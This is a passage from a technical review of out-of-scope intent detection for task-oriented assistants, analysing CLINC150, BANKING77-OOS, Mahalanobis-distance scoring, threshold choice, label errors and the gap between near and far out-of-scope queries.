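The 151st intent gets as many training examples as any other intent, but it has to represent every subject the assistant doesn't cover. Adding 150 examples to it raised BERT's OOS recall by 19 percentage points. Recall also rose for every classifier when the researchers halved the in-scope training data and kept all the OOS examples, though BERT's rose by only 0.6 points. They conclude that the proportion of OOS examples matters as well as the number.

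The two-stage system has a worse imbalance, with 15,000 in-scope training queries and only 250 OOS ones. One remedy was to train the binary classifier on only 1,000 in-scope queries. The other was to add 14,750 Wikipedia sentences to the OOS examples. This raised recall for three of the simpler classifiers but lowered it for BERT and for a small neural network that had done best without them. Encyclopaedia sentences don't sound like commands to an assistant, so a capable classifier may learn to reject little besides encyclopaedic prose.

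Thresholds gave erratic results when training data were limited. Rasa's recall was 31.2% on the full dataset, 1.0% with half the in-scope training data, and 0.0% when some intents had more training data than others. In the last case, the chosen threshold was so low that the system accepted all 1,000 OOS test queries. The way the researchers chose thresholds, discussed below, helps explain this.

### Distance scores on a fine-tuned model

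Podolskiy and colleagues used no OOS examples in training. They fine-tuned each model on the in-scope intents alone, scored the test queries, and averaged the results over ten runs. Their models included a bag-of-words classifier, which looks only at which words occur, a convolutional neural network (CNN), and several sizes of BERT and RoBERTa. As scores they compared MSP and the Mahalanobis distance with a likelihood ratio, the leading method on dialogue data at the time:

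d(x) = −log [L(x) / L_bg(x)].

Here L is the probability that a language model trained on in-scope queries assigns to the request, and L_bg is the probability from a second model trained on the same queries with their words randomly corrupted. The second model is meant to capture general word statistics, so that the ratio isolates content. But it can still learn meaning from the corrupted text, which weakens the contrast between the two models.

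The researchers also tested on two other datasets, ROSTD and SNIPS. ROSTD adds OOS utterances to the English part of a multilingual dialogue dataset with 12 intents. SNIPS has only seven intents and no OOS queries, so the researchers withheld some intents at random, kept about 75% of the data as in scope, and averaged the results over the possible splits. The figures below are percentages, and the false alarm rate is measured at 95% OOS recall.

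| Detector | CLINC150 AUROC | CLINC150 false alarm rate | ROSTD AUROC | SNIPS AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words, MSP | 91.5 | 31.7 | 94.2 | 92.4 |
| CNN, MSP | 94.1 | 26.4 | 95.2 | 93.7 |
| CNN, Mahalanobis | 95.2 | 16.4 | 98.1 | 87.1 |
| Likelihood ratio | 91.4 | 37.0 | 97.7 | 83.5 |
| RoBERTa, MSP | 97.1 | 11.6 | 99.3 | 95.3 |
| RoBERTa, Mahalanobis | 98.4 | 6.8 | 99.8 | 97.6 |

On CLINC150, switching from MSP to Mahalanobis distance raised RoBERTa's AUROC by only 1.3 points, but it cut false alarms by about 40%, from roughly 522 to 306 needless rejections among the 4,500 in-scope test queries. The gain depends on the embeddings. With the CNN on SNIPS, Mahalanobis distance did worse than MSP.

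The comparison also includes the distance-aware training of Liu, Lin and Padhy, discussed in the previous section. With BERT, their method had reached an AUROC of 96.9% on CLINC150, with a spread of 1.0 point between runs. Ordinary fine-tuning, with the Mahalanobis distance used for detection, reached 97.3%. The difference is too small to rank the two methods, but there is no sign that the extra constraint in distance-aware training helps on this dataset.

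ROSTD's OOS utterances are mainly subjective, underspecified or overly emotional, so they differ from the supported requests in tone as well as in intent. A detector could reject many of them for their tone alone, which may partly explain the near-perfect result.

### The geometry behind the distance score

To explain these results, Podolskiy and colleagues measured where fine-tuned RoBERTa places CLINC150's in-scope queries. The average cosine similarity between the centres of two intents was 0, with a standard deviation of 0.08, so the centres were nearly at right angles. For the CNN, the average was 0.35. RoBERTa's centres were also almost the same distance from the origin (19.75, with a standard deviation of 0.23), so they lay close to the surface of a sphere. Queries pointed in nearly the same direction as their own intent's centre, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, or an angle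 of about 16 degrees.

If every in-scope embedding is close to one of 150 vectors, all in-scope embeddings lie close to the subspace those vectors span, which has at most 150 dimensions. RoBERTa-base embeddings have 768 dimensions, which leaves more than 600 directions in which in-scope queries hardly vary. A request that deviates in any of these directions stands out.

The researchers checked this by rotating the embedding space to its principal components, the directions of greatest variance in the training data, sorted from largest to smallest. One version of the distance then adds up only the terms from the N-th component on:

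d(x) = Σ_{i≥N} y_i² / λ_i,

where y_i is the deviation of the request from the mean of all in-scope data along component i, and λ_i is the variance of the in-scope data along it. When they plotted the individual terms for the test queries, in-scope and OOS queries separated clearly beyond the 150th component. The separation was much weaker for the CNN and for RoBERTa without fine-tuning, so it comes from training a large pretrained model on the intents. The shortened distance detected OOS queries about as well as the full one, even though it makes no use of the intent labels. Plain Euclidean distance, which gives every direction the same weight, did far worse.

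This suggests that the score largely measures how far a request's embedding lies outside the subspace that all supported intents share. The embedding of a question about sports teams would probably have components that no supported intent produces. A near request shares most of its features with a supported intent, so its embedding may lie well within the subspace and close to one of the centres. The published plots do not separate near from far queries, but the errors fit this explanation.

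### Which requests still get through

Some of the worst errors that Podolskiy and colleagues found on CLINC150 came from wrong labels in the dataset. "Give me the weather forecast for today" is labelled out of scope, although the dataset has a weather intent, and the detector accepted it as in scope. Other errors involved requests close to a supported action. The "text" intent covers only sending a text message, but the detector also accepted "read my friend's text message". The detector also mistook a question about Jennifer Aniston's age for a question about the assistant's age, which is a supported intent.

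The same problem appears on SNIPS, where RoBERTa with the Mahalanobis distance had an average false alarm rate of 12.3%, with a standard deviation of 10.3 points. The researchers attribute this variation to which intents are supported in each split. Detection is hard when the intent for finding film screenings is supported and the one for finding a creative work is not, because the model can't learn the difference between them from the remaining five or so intents. They conclude that semantically similar requests are the greatest challenge for the method, and give the example of an assistant that supports only one of two related actions.

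Five years later, a large language model made similar mistakes on CLINC150. Löwe and Silcock (2026), in *Agentic Clustering*, had Claude Opus 4.7 read samples of the 5,500 test queries and write a list of categories with descriptions. GPT-5-mini, a cheaper model, then assigned each query to a category or to "out of scope". Without any threshold, it rejected 891 of the 1,000 OOS queries (89% recall) and 96 of the 4,500 in-scope ones (a 2% false alarm rate). These results are only loosely comparable with those of trained classifiers, because Opus derived the categories from the same queries that GPT-5-mini later sorted, while a company would start from its own list of supported intents.

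GPT-5-mini accepted "what is the cashback rate for my credit card" as a request for the current balance of rewards, although a rate is not a balance. It also placed "restart my newspaper delivery for monday" under a category for orders, which it described as only the "closest" fit. The model often rejected supported requests because of how the categories were worded. For example, the description for blocked accounts covered customers who ask why an account is frozen, so the model rejected "how can i unfreeze my bank account". Editing a category's description can therefore change which requests the system accepts.

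Löwe and Silcock found the same mislabelled weather query, as well as errors among the in-scope labels. Five requests to change the name on a credit card account are labelled as PIN changes, and three messages about a lost school report card are labelled as reports of a lost bank card.

Label errors matter more as detectors approach a perfect score. A perfect detector would score a weather query wrongly labelled OOS like any other in-scope query, so by chance it would rank as more likely to be OOS than only about half of them. Each 1% of wrong labels in the OOS test set therefore lowers the highest achievable AUROC by about half a point. The best result of Podolskiy and colleagues is 1.6 points short of 100%, and if 3% of the OOS labels were wrong, that would explain nearly all of the gap. Differences of a few tenths of a point between detectors on CLINC150 are therefore hard to interpret.

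### How 52% recall and 98% AUROC fit together

Unlike AUROC, recall depends on the threshold. Larson and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest validation score across all intents, counting "out of scope" as one more intent. Their validation set has 3,000 in-scope queries and 100 OOS ones. OOS queries therefore make up about 3% of the score if it is the share of all queries classified correctly, or about 0.7% (one of 151 intents) if it is an average over intents.

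Such a rule discourages rejection. If RoBERTa with the Mahalanobis distance performed on this validation set as it did on the test set, then at 95% recall it would reject about 204 in-scope queries to catch 95 OOS ones. Unless the classifier would have misclassified more than half of those 204 anyway, the rejections would lower the score, and the rule would select a threshold that rejects fewer queries.

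The Gaussian model from the previous section, in which the mean scores lie d standard deviations apart, shows how strong the effect can be. Assume also that the classifier labels every accepted in-scope query correctly. With m in-scope queries for each OOS query, the threshold that gets the most queries right lies

t = d/2 + ln(m)/d

standard deviations above the in-scope mean. An AUROC of 97% corresponds to d = 2.66 and gives these results:

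| In-scope queries per OOS query | OOS recall | In-scope queries rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 9% |
| 4.5, as in the CLINC150 test set | 78% | 3% |
| 30, as in the validation set | 52% | 0.5% |

The detector and its AUROC of 97% are the same in every row. With the validation set's mix, its recall is 52%, almost exactly the same as BERT's. The match is partly luck, since real scores aren't Gaussian and rejecting a query that the classifier would have got wrong doesn't lower its accuracy. Still, the calculation shows that a detector with a recall near 50% can rank queries well.

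Part of the gap between the two studies is probably real progress. RoBERTa detected out-of-scope requests better than BERT, and Podolskiy and colleagues suggest this is because it was trained on a larger and more diverse collection of text. Mahalanobis distance also improved on MSP. But Podolskiy and colleagues do not report recall at a threshold chosen as in Larson and colleagues' study, which does not report AUROC, so the contributions of model, score and threshold can't be separated.

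As in the banking example, precision also depends on the mix of requests. At 95% recall, RoBERTa with the Mahalanobis distance would reject 950 OOS and about 306 in-scope queries from the CLINC150 test set, so 76% of its rejections would be correct. If only one request in 31 were out of scope, as in the validation set, only 32% of its rejections would be correct, despite its AUROC of 98.4%.

AUROC also doesn't measure whether accepted queries get the correct intent. A detector may correctly score a request to change a PIN as in scope while the classifier assigns it to the intent for lost cards. *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (2026) uses CLINC150 more strictly, requiring the system both to reject OOS queries and to give each in-scope query its correct intent.

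### Results with less data, later updates and other protocols

The high scores on CLINC150 come from detectors trained on 100 queries per intent. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (Talur, Smirnov and Missault, 2023) examines detection with five or ten. The paper went online in September 2026, but it carries a 2023 copyright line and compares methods from 2021 or earlier, so it fills a gap in the research on older methods and doesn't describe current models.

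The problem is the covariance matrix Σ, which has to be inverted to compute the Mahalanobis distance. A covariance matrix estimated from n queries can have nonzero variance in at most n − 1 directions. Five examples of each of the 12 ROSTD intents make 60 queries, so at least 709 of RoBERTa's 768 directions appear to have no variance, and Σ has no inverse. The usual substitute, a pseudoinverse, gives those directions zero weight. If the geometry that Podolskiy and colleagues describe also holds with few examples, many of those directions are the ones in which OOS requests differ from supported ones.

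Talur and colleagues tested this explanation by keeping the model trained on five examples per intent and estimating Σ from all 30,000 training queries instead of 60. AUROC on ROSTD rose from 85.0% to 98.9%. The embeddings had therefore been good enough all along. A developer with 60 examples can't use this fix, so the authors turned to "shrinkage" and other estimators designed for small samples. Shrinkage blends the estimate with a multiple of the identity matrix I:

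Σ_shrunk = (1 − α) Σ + α (tr Σ / D) I,

where tr Σ is the sum of the variances, D is the number of dimensions, and α was 0.1. Every direction now has some variance, and directions with little of it carry a large weight in the distance.

| AUROC with five examples per intent | ROSTD | SNIPS | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, ordinary covariance | 85.1% | 76.6% | 94.3% |
| Mahalanobis, shrinkage | 94.4% | 90.2% | 94.8% |
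| Energy score | 93.9% | 88.9% | 95.0% |
| MSP | 92.1% | 89.3% | 94.1% |

The correction made a large difference on ROSTD and SNIPS but very little on CLINC150, where five examples for each of 150 intents already provide 750 queries. With ten examples per intent, the corrected and uncorrected distances on CLINC150 differed by no more than 0.02 points. In the five-example test, the best methods still rejected about 22% of CLINC150's in-scope queries at 95% recall, compared with the 6.8% that Podolskiy and colleagues report for the full training set. The amount of training data therefore matters more on CLINC150 than the choice of score.

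Updating a trained model can also make detection worse. Prajapati and Pushp (2026), in *Does Personalization Break Trust?*, trained DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, on CLINC150 and then taught it five new intents from five examples each. They used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The AUROC of MSP fell from 96.4% before the update to 88.6% after it. With the Mahalanobis distance, using recomputed centres and covariance, AUROC fell by only 0.4 points. Most of the drop with MSP therefore came from the confidence score, not the embeddings. Replacing MSP with the Mahalanobis distance recovered most of the loss on three of five datasets.

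Other recent figures for CLINC150 come from different protocols. In *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding*, Xu, Kang and Lü (2026) train on 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents and treat the rest as out of scope. Their method draws several boundaries around each intent. Its F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for the OOS class falls from 95.0% to 92.0% to 87.1% as the share of known intents grows, while MSP scores between 59% and 64%. They attribute the decline to greater overlap between supported and unsupported requests.

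The changing share of out-of-scope queries could by itself produce much of that decline. A detector that always has 90% recall and a 10% false alarm rate has an F1 of 93% when three quarters of the queries are out of scope, but only 82% when one quarter are. Xu and colleagues also write that F1 falls for all methods as more intents become known, but in their own results it rises for MSP on CLINC150. Their best OOS scores came with worse results on supported requests. With 75% of intents known, the average F1 over those intents was 66%, against 89% for an older boundary method. They also re-split the data 6:1:3. If they did so at random, phrasings from one crowd worker may appear in both training and test data, which the original split prevented.

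Even the set of OOS test queries varies between papers. *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (2024) moves all 1,200 OOS queries into the test set because its method needs none for training. This is reasonable, but it means two results reported on CLINC150 may come from different test sets.

Classification of supported requests has less room for improvement. *DeepOpen* (Song, Naseem and Yuan, 2026) combined four classifiers and assigned the right intent to 4,411 of the 4,500 in-scope test queries, or 98.0%. BERT scored 96% to 97% in 2019. These figures cover only the 150 supported intents and do not measure rejection. High accuracy does not guarantee good rejection, and some models have no useful confidence signal. The memory network in *Exponential Capacity in Multilayer Hetero-Associative Neural Networks* (2026) retrieves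 the correct intent for 78% of the queries it has stored, but its confidence separates in-scope from OOS queries with an AUROC of 51.3%, close to guessing.

### What CLINC150 leaves untested

Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, use CLINC150 to test both far and near detection. In the far test, the detector must distinguish CLINC150 queries from online newsgroup posts. In the near test, it must distinguish CLINC150's OOS queries from queries that belong to its 150 intents. The detector looks for unusual sequences of internal features in Gemma 2, an open language model from Google, without fine-tuning it. Its performance in the near test "degrades sharply" with the smaller of two model sizes. Shaheen and Mendelson think the smaller model's features are too coarse to tell so many specific intents apart, so the failure may have as much to do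 with the number of supported intents as with how closely the OOS queries resemble them.

Talur and colleagues tested the effect of the number of supported intents by training models on subsets of the 150 intents while keeping the OOS queries fixed. As the number of intents grew from 3 to 20, the distance from an OOS query to the nearest intent centre shrank by 20%, and with all 150 intents the average distance was 37% smaller. Detection got worse as intents were added. The OOS queries are therefore closest to the supported ones when an assistant covers all ten domains, but many deployed assistants serve a single business. Zhang and colleagues checked a sample and found that nearly all of these queries are far from the ones a bank's assistant would support.

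The bag-of-words result supports the same conclusion. In tests by Podolskiy and colleagues, a classifier that ignores word order and has no pretraining reached an AUROC of 91.5%. That score would be hard to reach unless most OOS queries contained words that are rare in the supported intents, or lacked the words that mark them. If the bank supported questions about the amount of a water bill, such a classifier would have very little evidence that "What day do I have to pay my water bill" was out of scope.

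Since AUROC averages over the OOS queries, a detector can score 98.4% and still do badly on near ones. Suppose that 960 of the 1,000 test queries were far and ranked perfectly, while the other 40 were near and had an AUROC of 60%, little better than guessing. The overall AUROC would be 0.96 × 100% + 0.04 × 60% = 98.4%, the same as the best result published by Podolskiy and colleagues. This split is invented, but it is consistent with the published score.

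Detectors score lower on datasets whose OOS requests come from withheld intents. In Prajapati and Pushp's experiments, the same kind of model with the same MSP score had an AUROC of 96.4% on the OOS queries of CLINC150, before any update, and between 84.2% and 94.5% on four datasets with withheld intents. On Banking77, where all 77 intents concern banking, it was 87.3%. These datasets also differ from CLINC150 in size, wording and number of intents, so the comparison can't establish that the similarity between OOS and supported requests caused the drop. A cleaner test would hold the domain constant and change only which of its intents the system supports.

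## Experiments that withhold intents from the same domain

In work first posted in 2021, Zhang and colleagues removed some intents from a list of banking intents and used the queries for those intents as near OOS requests. They used the ordinary OOS queries of CLINC150 as far ones. With RoBERTa and five training examples per intent, the banking classifier rejected 97.0% of the far queries but only 78.4% of the near ones. All the models they tested date from 2018 to 2020, so the figures describe an earlier generation of classifiers.

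### Turning supported intents into near queries

The researchers treated CLINC150's out-of-scope queries as far from the supported intents. To justify this, they checked 100 of the queries and found that four related to banking and none to credit cards. They then built two datasets that add out-of-scope queries close to the supported intents.

CLINC-Single-Domain-OOS uses the banking and credit card domains of CLINC150, with a separate classifier for each. Each domain has 15 intents, of which the researchers withheld five that they judged similar in meaning to some of the remaining ten.

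| Domain | Withheld intents (near OOS) | Supported intents |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | balance, bill_due, min_payment, freeze_account, transfer | account_blocked, bill_balance, interest_rate, order_checks, pay_bill, pin_change, report_fraud, routing, spending_history, transactions |
| Credit cards | report_lost_card, improve_credit_score, rewards_balance, application_status, replacement_card_duration | credit_score, credit_limit, new_card, card_declined, international_fees, apr, redeem_rewards, credit_limit_change, damaged_card, expiration_date |

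The withheld intents vary in how closely they resemble supported ones. The intent freeze_account is close to account_blocked, and bill_due is close to bill_balance, but transfer has no match as close among the ten supported intents. Recall probably varies widely across the five withheld intents, which a single combined figure doesn't show.

BANKING77-OOS is built from BANKING77, a dataset with 77 fine-grained banking intents and no OOS queries. The researchers withheld 27 of the intents at random. *Domain Adaptation in Intent Classification Systems* (2024), a review, describes these 27 as semantically similar to the supported ones, although they were not selected for similarity. Random selection can also withhold two similar intents together. In this case it withheld both getting_virtual_card and get_disposable_virtual_card, so the classifier could not confuse one with the other.

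The far queries in both datasets come from CLINC150. In BANKING77-OOS, the near and supported queries come from another collection with different wording and punctuation. This makes its near and far results harder to compare, because a detector could reject some far queries for their style. In CLINC-Single-Domain-OOS, all the queries come from the same crowd-sourcing project, so the contrast between near and far queries depends mostly on meaning.

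Larson and colleagues kept each worker's in-scope queries within one split. When Zhang and colleagues reorganised the data, they moved 20 randomly chosen training queries per intent into the test set. Two fifths of the in-scope test queries may therefore come from workers who also wrote training queries, which would make these queries easier to recognise. The effect is probably small when the classifier sees only five or ten training examples per intent.

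### Training with few examples and choosing a threshold

The five pretrained models were BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT (a compact relative of BERT), ELECTRA (pretrained to spot replaced words) and ToD-BERT (a BERT trained further on task-oriented dialogues). Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of each model on five or ten examples per supported intent (5-shot and 10-shot training). They used no OOS queries in training. For each model, they tried twelve combinations of learning rate and training length and repeated each ten times.

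Every classifier applied a threshold to the maximum softmax probability. The researchers set the threshold by the rule already described, which maximises the sum of in-scope accuracy and OOS recall on development data. The rule comes from *Discriminative Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference* (2020), an earlier paper by several members of the same group. That paper contrasts the rule with the measure Larson and colleagues used, joint accuracy, which is the share of all queries handled correctly. On CLINC150's validation set, joint accuracy gives OOS recall only a thirtieth of the weight of in-scope accuracy.

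The rule for choosing the threshold has a large effect on OOS recall. On the full CLINC150, the 2020 paper's RoBERTa classifier, which used the equal-weight rule, had an in-scope accuracy of 92.9% and an OOS recall of 90.2%, while Larson and colleagues' BERT classifier had 96.2% and 52.3%. At the validation set's mix of in-scope and OOS queries, BERT would still have the higher joint accuracy, at 94.8% against 92.8%. RoBERTa is also the better model, so the rule doesn't account for all of the difference in recall, but the comparison supports the earlier calculation that a threshold chosen for joint accuracy can make a good detector look poor.

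A drawback of equal weighting is that a system that rejects everything still gets a sum of 100, from an in-scope accuracy of 0% and an OOS recall of 100%. On BANKING77-OOS with five examples per intent, ALBERT rejected 89.5% of near queries but handled only 20.3% of supported ones correctly. Its sum was 109.8, only 9.8 more than rejecting everything would score, so its high recall is little evidence that it can tell the two kinds of query apart.

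### The gap between near and far queries

The table gives RoBERTa's test results in percent. Zhang and colleagues tuned the threshold separately for near and far queries, so in-scope accuracy can differ between the two halves of a row.

| Dataset and examples per intent | In-scope accuracy, near test | Near OOS recall | In-scope accuracy, far test | Far OOS recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, 5 | 83.8 | 78.4 | 83.8 | 97.0 |
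| Banking, 10 | 76.6 | 86.4 | 89.2 | 95.6 |
| Credit cards, 5 | 64.5 | 86.8 | 81.2 | 96.7 |
| Credit cards, 10 | 81.0 | 83.9 | 87.5 | 94.6 |
| BANKING77-OOS, 5 | 43.0 | 83.1 | 62.1 | 93.9 |
| BANKING77-OOS, 10 | 59.7 | 79.1 | 70.3 | 94.0 |

In most rows, the recall gap understates the problem. On BANKING77-OOS with ten examples, recall was 14.9 points lower for near queries, and the stricter threshold also lowered in-scope accuracy by 10.6 points. In the first row, in-scope accuracy and its spread between runs were the same in both tests, so the researchers almost certainly used the same trained models and threshold. If so, the 18.6-point drop in recall comes from the queries alone.

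The pattern holds across the other models. Across five models, three sets of intents and two training sizes, recall was lower for near queries in 28 of 30 comparisons. The two exceptions were ALBERT and ELECTRA on Banking with five examples. Their in-scope accuracy was about 10 points lower in the near test, so they maintained their recall by rejecting more supported queries. In the 11 comparisons where in-scope accuracy was identical in both tests, recall was 7.8 to 19.0 points lower for near queries, with an average gap of 13.3 points.

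RoBERTa generally performed best and ALBERT worst. Zhang and colleagues suspect that more pretraining data and better pretraining objectives make a model more robust to both kinds of OOS query. Pretraining on relevant data did not bring the same benefit. ToD-BERT was pretrained on many dialogues with assistants, but with ten examples per intent it rejected only 70.2% of near OOS queries about credit cards, the lowest recall in the study.

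### Confident errors that go to particular intents

Zhang and colleagues also plotted each model's confidence on the Banking development queries. Far queries tended to get low confidence. Near queries got higher confidence, close to or overlapping with that of supported queries, so no threshold could separate near queries from supported ones well.

They then looked at which supported intents RoBERTa, trained on the full 50 examples per intent, assigned to the accepted near queries. It tended to assign queries from a given withheld intent to one particular supported intent, as with bill_due and bill_balance. This helps explain the high confidence, because a single similar intent can receive nearly all of the probability.

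Supported queries can have the opposite problem when the list of intents is finely divided. *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (2023), a study of detectors for virtual assistants, gives the example of a customer who asks to speak to an agent about a retirement account. The classifier is likely to give "retirement account" about as much probability as the correct intent, "agent". Such overlaps are probably common in BANKING77-OOS, which keeps 50 intents about a single bank.

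RoBERTa's confidence on near queries rose when Zhang and colleagues increased the training data from five examples per intent to the full set. They interpret this as overconfidence. More examples of bill_balance plausibly strengthen the link between that intent and its typical wording, which due-date questions share. Higher confidence on near queries doesn't by itself mean worse detection, though, because confidence on supported queries can rise too. An AUROC for each training size would show whether detection got worse, but the paper reports recall at tuned thresholds instead.

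Judging by those recall figures, more data mostly helps with supported queries. When RoBERTa went from five to ten examples per intent, the sum of in-scope accuracy and near OOS recall rose by 13.6 points for credit cards and 12.7 for BANKING77-OOS. All of the improvement came from in-scope accuracy, and near OOS recall fell slightly in both. For Banking, the sum rose by only 0.8 points.

The nearest-neighbour method from the 2020 paper trains a model on pairs of queries to judge whether they have the same intent. One of its published examples of a mismatch pairs a question about when a bill is due with one about the amounts due for utilities and cable. A bank that supports bill_balance but not bill_due needs the model to make this distinction, but the model can learn it this way only when both intents are in the training data. With ten supported intents and five examples of each, the method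 generates 2,250 mismatched pairs, none of which contrasts bill_balance with the unsupported bill_due.

The paper tested its method on single domains, including banking and credit cards, but it kept all 15 intents in each domain supported and used CLINC150's usual OOS queries as the unsupported requests. Its good results there are therefore for far queries. Zhang and colleagues later tried two newer methods based on contrastive learning, which trains a model to place similar sentences close together and others farther apart. They report no promising improvement on either near or far queries.

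### What happens when the shared words are hidden

Shared vocabulary is an obvious possible cause of these errors. Questions about due dates and questions about amounts both contain "bill", so a classifier that relied on this word would confuse them. Zhang and colleagues tested this idea on the pairs of intents that RoBERTa confused most. For each pair, they found the five most frequent words that the two intents shared, excluding common function words. They replaced these words in the development queries with the mask symbol used in RoBERTa's pretraining, then ran the fully trained classifier again.

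Most of the confused intent pairs stayed confused after masking. For bill_due and bill_balance, the masked words were "bill", "pay", "need", "know" and "due". One due-date question became "i ____ to ____ what day i ____ to ____ my water ____", and the classifier still assigned it to bill_balance with 0.84 confidence. For improve_credit_score and credit_score, the masked words were "credit", "score", "tell", "want" and "like". A request to improve a credit score became "i'd ____ to make my ____ ____ better", which the classifier assigned to credit_limit_change with 0.86 confidence.

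The classifier can therefore make the error even when those five words are hidden. It may still depend on them, because hiding a word from RoBERTa doesn't remove all the information about it. In pretraining, the model learned to predict masked words from their context. It can easily predict "bill" after "what day" and "my water", and the classifier may respond to the predicted word much as it would to the printed one.

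Other clues also remained visible, because Zhang and colleagues masked only the top five shared words. Masking ten or fifteen would have left little of many queries. "Water" stayed in the due-date question, and a classifier trained on questions about utility bills has probably learned to associate it with bill_balance. "What day" stayed too, and should count against bill_balance. The classifier didn't use those words, which fits the theory that a feature that never separates supported intents in training has no reliable influence on the output.

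The credit score example suggests some dependence on keywords. The researchers chose this pair because the classifier tended to confuse improve_credit_score with credit_score. When "credit" and "score" were hidden, it chose a different supported intent. The hidden words may have determined which wrong intent it picked, though not whether it was confident. The example is only one sentence, and the paper doesn't report the classifier's prediction for the unmasked version.

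The high confidence is also hard to interpret. The classifier was fine-tuned on complete sentences, so a query with five words masked is an unfamiliar kind of input, and softmax can give such an input a high top probability for reasons unrelated to its meaning. The test would be more informative with two controls, one masking five randomly chosen words and the other masking "what day" but not "bill". If confidence stayed the same in the second control, that would show directly that the classifier doesn't use the words that distinguish the query from a supported request.

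### How far the thresholds and precision figures can be trusted

Few-shot training is meant to imitate a developer who has little data, but the thresholds in this study relied on a large development set. In the 5-shot Banking test, the classifier learned from 50 queries, while the development set had 900 (500 supported and 400 near OOS). The 2020 paper acknowledges that a developer with few examples would not always have a large enough development set.

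The near queries in the development and test sets also came from the same withheld intents. For Banking, Zhang and colleagues used 80 examples of bill_due when choosing the threshold, then tested on 70 other examples of the same intent. A bank can't collect examples of a request it hasn't anticipated, and if it had 80 examples of bill_due, it could add the intent. The published near recall is therefore probably higher than it would be for intents that nobody foresaw. A stricter design would tune the threshold on some withheld intents and test it on others.

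Experiments can also use separate thresholds for near and far queries, but a deployed assistant gets both kinds and has to apply one threshold to all of them. On BANKING77-OOS with ten examples, the threshold suited to far queries gives 70.3% in-scope accuracy but presumably rejects fewer than 79.1% of near queries. The threshold suited to near queries lowers in-scope accuracy to 59.7%.

Precision needs even more caution, because the Banking test has 350 near queries but 1,000 far ones. RoBERTa's precision with five examples per intent was 78.6% in the near test and 92.9% in the far test. The published averages make it possible to work out roughly how many supported queries it rejected:

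| | Near test | Far test |
|---|---|---|
| OOS queries | 350 | 1,000 |
| OOS queries rejected | 274 | 970 |
| All rejections implied by the precision | 349 | 1,044 |
| Supported queries rejected, out of 500 | 75 | 74 |

The classifier rejected about 15% of supported queries in both tests. If the far test had also had 350 OOS queries, its precision would have been about 82%. So about 3 of the 14 points between the two precision figures come from the difficulty of near queries, and the other 11 from the size of the test sets.

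The same calculation gives a different result for BANKING77-OOS, where the lower precision on near queries reflects more mistaken rejections of supported queries. The 50 supported intents have 2,000 test queries, or 40 each. At that rate, the 27 withheld intents would have 1,080 near queries, close to the 1,000 far queries. With ten examples per intent, RoBERTa caught 79% of near queries, and its precision was 55.8% for near queries and 73.3% for far ones. These figures imply that it rejected about 34% of supported queries in the near test, twice the 17% it rejected in the far test.

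### Later tests with withheld intents

Later papers also distinguish near from far requests, but they often create their own splits, which makes progress hard to measure. *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* adopts Zhang and colleagues' terms, but where a dataset has no OOS queries, it withholds randomly chosen intents that make up about 25% of the training examples. Other work withholds 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents at random. Results on these splits are no substitute for new results on CLINC-Single-Domain-OOS or BANKING77-OOS, because detection depends heavily on which intents the system keeps.

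The closest recent test is in *Navigating the Unknown* by Sali and Toraman (2025), who withheld half of the intents in BANKING77 and used the full training data for the rest. Their baseline was a small classifier with a fixed confidence threshold of 0.9, which needs no OOS development data. It had an F1 of 92.7% on supported intents but rejected only 42.5% of queries from the withheld ones. (Their reported OOS F1, 61.1%, is slightly higher than that recall allows even with perfect precision, so one of the two figures must be wrong.) The low recall shows how much tuning a threshold on OOS examples can make a confidence score look better than it is.

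Their best result for near queries combined this classifier with GPT-4o, a large language model from 2024. The classifier proposed an intent, and GPT-4o then decided whether the request belonged to it. With a prompt that told GPT-4o to be sceptical, recall rose to 84.0%, while F1 on supported intents fell only to 89.7%. Zhang and colleagues' RoBERTa had a near recall of 79.1% and an in-scope accuracy of 59.7%, so the newer system looks far better on supported requests. Some of that improvement must come from its larger training set, which has about 130 examples per intent instead of ten.

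The GPT-4o check plausibly has an advantage over a confidence threshold. It compares the request with examples of one intent, and GPT-4o can use what it learned in training about the difference between an amount and a date. The classifier has to learn that difference from the supported intents, whose examples may not show it.

Even so, BANKING77 remained harder than the other public datasets in the study. When Sali and Toraman withheld half of CLINC150's intents, the same sceptical prompt rejected 99.4% of the withheld queries. They suspect that label errors and overlapping intents explain the low scores on BANKING77. If so, the same problems affect BANKING77-OOS. When annotators assigned nearly identical questions to different intents, withholding one of those intents creates OOS queries that no detector can separate from supported ones. Faulty labels may therefore explain part of the gap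 that Zhang and colleagues measured on that dataset.

Sali and Toraman tested only near queries, so their results show better detection but not whether the gap between near and far has narrowed. In 2026, Shaheen and Mendelson tested both and still found near detection "substantially more challenging", which they attribute to the surface form that supported and unsupported queries share when both come from one dataset. But their far tests use newsgroup posts as the supported data, while their near tests split other datasets by class. The drop in performance therefore combines the effect of nearness with the effect of changing the supported classes. The Banking test of 2021 kept those classes fixed.

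## Experiments with requests written to resemble supported ones

Withholding intents from training produces out-of-scope requests that resemble supported ones only if the dataset already contains similar intents. Researchers can instead create hard negatives, which are out-of-scope requests designed to resemble a supported intent. In *Generating Hard-Negative Out-of-Scope Data with ChatGPT for Intent Classification*, Li, Larson and Leach (2024) used GPT-3.5 to write hard negatives for five datasets and kept 3,732 of them. A BERT classifier trained on BANKING77 had an AUROC of 96.4% on ordinary out-of-scope requests but 81.0% on hard negatives. Adding hard negatives to its training data raised its AUROC on hard negatives to 99.6%, although some of that gain may come from learning how GPT-3.5 writes.

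### How GPT-3.5 wrote the hard negatives

For each supported intent, Li and colleagues collected the five most common words in its training queries, leaving out function words and very short words. They picked two, gave GPT-3.5 the name of the intent and five example queries, and asked for questions that contained both words but were unrelated to the intent. For CLINC150's "translate" intent, GPT-3.5 used "hello" and "say" to write "Should I say hello to my neighbors every morning". The questions resembled supported queries less when only one word was required, and when three or more were required, GPT-3.5 often left a word out or wrote a question that was in scope.

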